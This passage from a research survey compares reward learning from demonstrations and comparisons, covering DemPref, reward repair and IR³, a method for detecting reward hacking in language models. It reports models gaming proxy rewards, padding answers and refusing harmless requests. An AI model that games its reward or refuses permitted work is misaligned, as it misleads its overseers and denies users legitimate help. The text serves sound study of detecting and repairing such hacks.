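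The experiments come closest to this test with best-of-n sampling. Fanconi and colleagues used their finished rewards to choose the best of 16 solutions, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases. RARO's critic chose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. These results show that the finished rewards contain useful information about quality, but choosing the best of 16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8.

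Sun and van der Schaar report a larger KL divergence, about 10, in their test with GPT-4 as judge. By the best-of-n formula, that requires about 60,000 samples per request. If the figure is right, their reward from demonstrations withstood strong optimisation, since the chosen answers still beat the fine-tuned model's. A comparison at a single KL divergence cannot show whether the true reward had already peaked and begun to fall.

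Bou and colleagues' multiplication and Countdown tasks would suit a direct test of reward hacking. A researcher could freeze the finished judge, train a new policy against it from the original starting point, and use the verifier to check whether the true score falls while the judge's reward keeps rising.

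## Studies that compare or combine the two kinds of data

Most of the experiments so far learned each reward from one kind of data, but a few studies use both kinds on the same task. The Atari experiments did this mainly to help the policy explore. Robot studies went further by merging demonstrations and comparisons into a single estimate of the reward.

### A first estimate from demonstrations

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which forms a first estimate of the reward from demonstrations and refines it with preference comparisons. It starts with demonstrations because they narrow down the reward quickly, but people give clumsy ones when they have to steer a robot arm with seven joints. Comparisons are easier to get right, though each one reveals little about the reward.

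The reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let Φ(ξ) be the features of a trajectory ξ, added up over its steps. In the version that Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the probability of the weights w after one demonstration ξ_D and a series of comparisons is

$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta_D\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_D)\big)\;\prod_i \sigma\big(w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i^+) - w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i^-)\big),$$

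where ξ⁺ is the preferred trajectory in each pair and w has a length of at most 1. The coefficient β_D sets how far the method trusts the demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues set it to 0.02. At that value, the model treats a trajectory worth 10 more than another as only about 1.2 times as likely to be the demonstration, though it would win a direct comparison almost every time.

As printed in both papers, the first factor omits the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible demonstrations sum to one. That constant depends on the weights, and including it would compare the demonstration with its alternatives, as the IRL loop does. Without it, the formula raises the weight of any feature the demonstration has a lot of, even if every other trajectory has just as much.

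Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in simulations of driving, a moon landing and an arm reaching for a target. They measured the cosine of the angle between the learned and true reward weights, which is 1 when the two differ only in scale. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, DemPref reached a value that, without a demonstration, took 30 comparisons in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. The figures of 30 and 35 are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of runs with 25 comparisons. In the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. The researchers explain that good demonstrations were harder to produce in this task, so adding demonstrations made the method more confident in the wrong weights.

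### A trial with people and a real robot

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it twice, once with IRL from five demonstrations and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers trained a new policy on each learned reward in simulation and ran it on the robot in a changed scene. Participants judged the robot better at the task when it was trained with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

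The IRL rewards often gave too much weight to avoiding the block. In a test scene where the block was closer to the robot, the arm sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. A simplified reward with two features, closeness to the goal and distance from the block, can reproduce this failure. Suppose the true weights on these features are 0.8 and 0.6, and the learned weights are 0.6 and 0.8.

| Behaviour | Closeness to goal | Distance from block | True reward | Learned reward |
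|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, training scene | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Reach, test scene | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Stay back, either scene | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The learned reward is higher for the right behaviour in the training scene but higher for the wrong behaviour in the test scene, even though the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.96. A high cosine in the simulations therefore does not rule out reward hacking.

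The real robot's failure looks like reward hacking, but the researchers could not confirm this because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. They collected ratings of performance instead.

The trial is also weak evidence that comparisons are better than demonstrations, partly because DemPref used a demonstration too. Palan and colleagues chose the amounts of data so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user. That user's demonstrations came from a planning algorithm, but many of the real participants struggled with the keyboard controls. Easier controls might have narrowed the gap between the two systems.

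Some problems with demonstrations would remain even with better controls. Palan and colleagues cite a driving study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did themselves. Asking people to compare cautious and aggressive driving could reveal this preference, but recording more of their own driving would not.

### Information per item and information in the limit

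Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as "more accurate but less informative than demonstrations". By "less informative" they mean that the learner gains less from one comparison than from one demonstration. This is consistent with the proofs that noisy comparisons of outcomes leave less ambiguity than demonstrations do, because those proofs assume unlimited data.

One bit of information is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most 1 bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note. A demonstration can provide more because it is a choice among all possible trajectories. For example, if 1,024 routes are equally likely to be the best and a perfect expert takes the best one, a single recording provides 10 bits.

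Those bits may still leave an important question open. In the earlier gamble, a noisy expert behaves the same way if the payoffs for winning and losing are swapped, so even a million demonstrations provide no information about which reward is true. However, a person comparing a win with a loss prefers the win 95% of the time under the true reward and 5% of the time under the swapped one. If the learner initially considers the two rewards equally likely, a single comparison provides about 0.72 bits about which is true.

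Demonstrations can thus teach a learner a lot at first, yet leave certain questions about the reward unanswered however many more are added. Comparisons may take longer but can answer some of those questions. By the earlier theorem on combining sources, two sources with different ambiguities are always less ambiguous together. DemPref's tasks have no chance events, so the swap in this example could not arise there. Demonstrations in those tasks are useful mainly because they reduce the number of comparisons the learner must ask for.

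### Asking better questions

A badly chosen comparison provides far less than 1 bit of information about the reward. Palan and colleagues selected questions by volume removal, a rule that favours questions whose answers the learner cannot predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under this rule, because both answers are equally likely, even though the learner finds out nothing about the reward from either.

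They replace the rule with one that maximises expected information:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1, so the answer gives the learner no information. If half of the plausible rewards clearly favour one trajectory and half clearly favour the other, the second term is close to 0 and the answer gives almost 1 bit.

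Questions chosen this way are also easier to answer. Bıyık and colleagues tested them with 15 people on two simulated tasks and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants found the new questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from the new rule.

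Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration provides the same total information whenever it is given, but a learner that has already seen it can choose better questions. This argument works for a single question. In a series, the method picks the best next question without planning ahead, so the proof does not rule out that a series chosen without the demonstration could turn out better. They also note that choosing one question at a time has no general guarantee.

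### Ranking demonstrations

A demonstration can also be one of the options in a comparison. In one version of DemPref, people rank two new trajectories together with their own demonstration, and the winner replaces the demonstration in the next question. This kept at least one reasonable trajectory in every question and helped most when the original demonstration was poor. In the driving task, the ordinary method took far more than 25 questions to match what this version achieved with ten when the demonstration was poor, and about 20 when it was good.

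A ranking also provides more information than a single choice. Three trajectories have six possible orders, so ranking them can provide up to 2.6 bits, compared with up to 2.3 bits for picking the best of five. This fits the simulations of Palan and colleagues, in which ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five.

Ranked demonstrations can reduce the shortage of bad examples in expert data, since a reward that fits the ranking cannot give every recording the same score. Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Brown and others (2019) on learning rewards from ranked trajectories. But a ranking provides no direct evidence about behaviour unlike anything in the recordings, and an optimised policy may end up behaving that way. The DemPref experiments measured the accuracy of the weights and people's opinions of the robot, so they did not test what happens under harder optimisation.

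### Correcting a hand-written reward

The reward repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues starts from a human-written reward, not one learned from demonstrations. However, in three of its four test tasks, the reference policy used for comparisons was trained to copy recorded demonstrations.

| Task | Error in the hand-written reward | Behaviour it produces | Source of the reference policy |
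|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Real pandemic policies |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | A few runs of a tuned controller |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Autonomous cars block the slip road | A few runs of a model of human driving |
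| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent is at the sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | A policy trained to water only some tomatoes |

The method learns a correction g and adds it to the hand-written reward. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2 + g(\tau^-)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2\big],$$

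where τ⁺ is the preferred trajectory and τ⁻ the other. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second discourages any correction to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. In pairs that it ranks wrongly, the third term discourages raising the preferred trajectory's reward, so training mostly lowers the reward of the other one.

Suppose an agent has four options and the reference policy always takes B.

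| Option | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 10 |

The first policy takes A. People prefer B, so the method lowers A's learned reward to below 2. The next policy takes C. People prefer C to B, which matches the learned rewards, so the method makes no further correction. After one comparison, the policy's true reward has risen from 1 to 9, but the agent never discovers D. The method corrects overrated behaviour that the policy has found but can leave the best policy underrated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct similar cases and suggest more exploration as a remedy, but did not use it in their main experiments.

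These experiments used a known true reward, so they could measure hacking directly. A program labelled the comparisons using that reward, with Bradley-Terry noise. After two rounds of corrections, the repaired reward produced much better policies than comparisons alone in three tasks and equally good ones in the traffic task. Two rounds required 722 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks but over 12,000 in the pandemic task, which would be a lot of work for human judges. The averages come from only three runs. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was random, so demonstrations were not essential.

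The reward learned from comparisons alone was hackable. In the tomato task, people would prefer a trajectory that visits more tomatoes, and the simulated labels reflected this. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function rewarded the agent every time it entered a square with a tomato, although the true reward counted only the first visit. The resulting policy stayed at a single tomato.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards, which worked reliably across random starts. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task the true reward eventually fell, even though the repaired reward had worked there with less optimisation.

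The paper proves a weaker guarantee than these results might suggest. If people judge by regret without making mistakes, and every relevant pair has been compared, then a policy that stops changing is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable, under the 2022 definition, over a set containing only those two policies.

### A trained model's answers as demonstrations

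A language model trained on comparisons produces answers that another learner can treat as demonstrations. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies IRL to such answers to find out what the training rewarded. The method needs answers from the model before and after training but does not need access to the original reward model.

1. Mix one answer from the trained model with four from the earlier model, all to the same question.
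2. Train a reward network to give the trained model's answer the highest score.
3. Break the score down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each answer by a few active features from a large collection.
4. Collect examples of hacked answers and find the features that add an unusual amount to their scores.
5. Train the model further with those features removed or penalised.

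The loss in step 2 is

$$-\log \frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j^-)}},$$

where y⁺ comes from the trained model and each y⁻ from the earlier one. With unlimited data, R recovers the log ratio between the two models' answer probabilities, up to a constant for each question. This resembles Sun and van der Schaar's before-and-after classifier. They used the difference as a sign of quality, whereas Beigi and colleagues expect it to include the original reward model's mistakes as well.

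In step 4, the method flags a feature if its average contribution to the score on hacked answers is more than two standard deviations above normal. If padding usually adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked answers, it is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it. The method would not flag a helpfulness feature that usually adds 1.9 and adds 2.0 on hacked answers, even though its contribution is larger.

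To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models against five known reward models. The rank correlation between reconstructed and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. They then trained a new policy on the frozen reconstruction, one of the few retraining tests of an IRL reward for language models. The new policy scored 4.41 under the known reward, compared with 4.55 for the original trained model and 2.15 before training. Measured by KL divergence, it had moved only about half the way from the untrained model to the original trained model. The researchers used the same training settings as for the original model, so the result does not show what would happen under stronger optimisation.

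### Detecting and repairing hacks

Beigi and colleagues tested a detection method on three kinds of hacking: over-optimisation measured with a gold reward model, padding with unnecessary text, and refusing harmless requests. They report the probability that a hacked answer gets a higher hacking score than an ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. In the order listed, the method reached 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86, while the proxy reward alone reached 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71.

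They also compared several repairs. The table's first two columns of figures come from the test with a gold model, and the last column comes from the test on refusals.

| Policy | Gold score | Proxy score minus gold score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
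| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuned on its own cleaner answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Judging by the first two columns, penalising the flagged features lowered the proxy score from 5.38 to 4.79 while the gold score rose by 0.86, which is direct evidence that the original policy was hacking the proxy. The repaired policy also refused slightly more of the genuinely harmful requests (91.2% compared with 89.8%).

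The comparison with InfoRM is somewhat uneven because the new method also used labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues say 100 to 500 examples can be enough, but acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what hacking looks like. The method may therefore miss unexpected hacks. It also learns only from the policy's behaviour, which provides little evidence about reward model errors that the policy has not yet exploited.

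### What these studies leave untested

None of these four studies compares a reward learned only from demonstrations with one learned only from comparisons while keeping human effort, reward architecture and optimisation pressure the same.

| Study | Main comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues | Both sources against comparisons alone in simulation, and against demonstrations alone with people | Accuracy of the weights, people's ratings |
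| Bıyık and colleagues | Two ways of choosing comparisons | Accuracy of the weights, ease of answering, people's preferences |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A corrected hand-written reward against comparisons alone | True reward, including failures caused by hacking |
| Beigi and colleagues | A trained model before and after repair | Proxy and gold scores, frequency of known hacks |

Sun and van der Schaar's language-model test comes closer to a fair comparison of the two kinds of data, but GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations while people supplied the preferences, so the two did not take equal human effort.

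Human effort also cannot be measured by counting items. If a demonstration takes three minutes and a comparison takes 20 seconds, nine comparisons take as much time as one demonstration. Demonstrations may be more useful when people have only a few minutes, but comparisons may overtake them as the data grow. A fair test would therefore need several time budgets, as well as several levels of optimisation for each reward.
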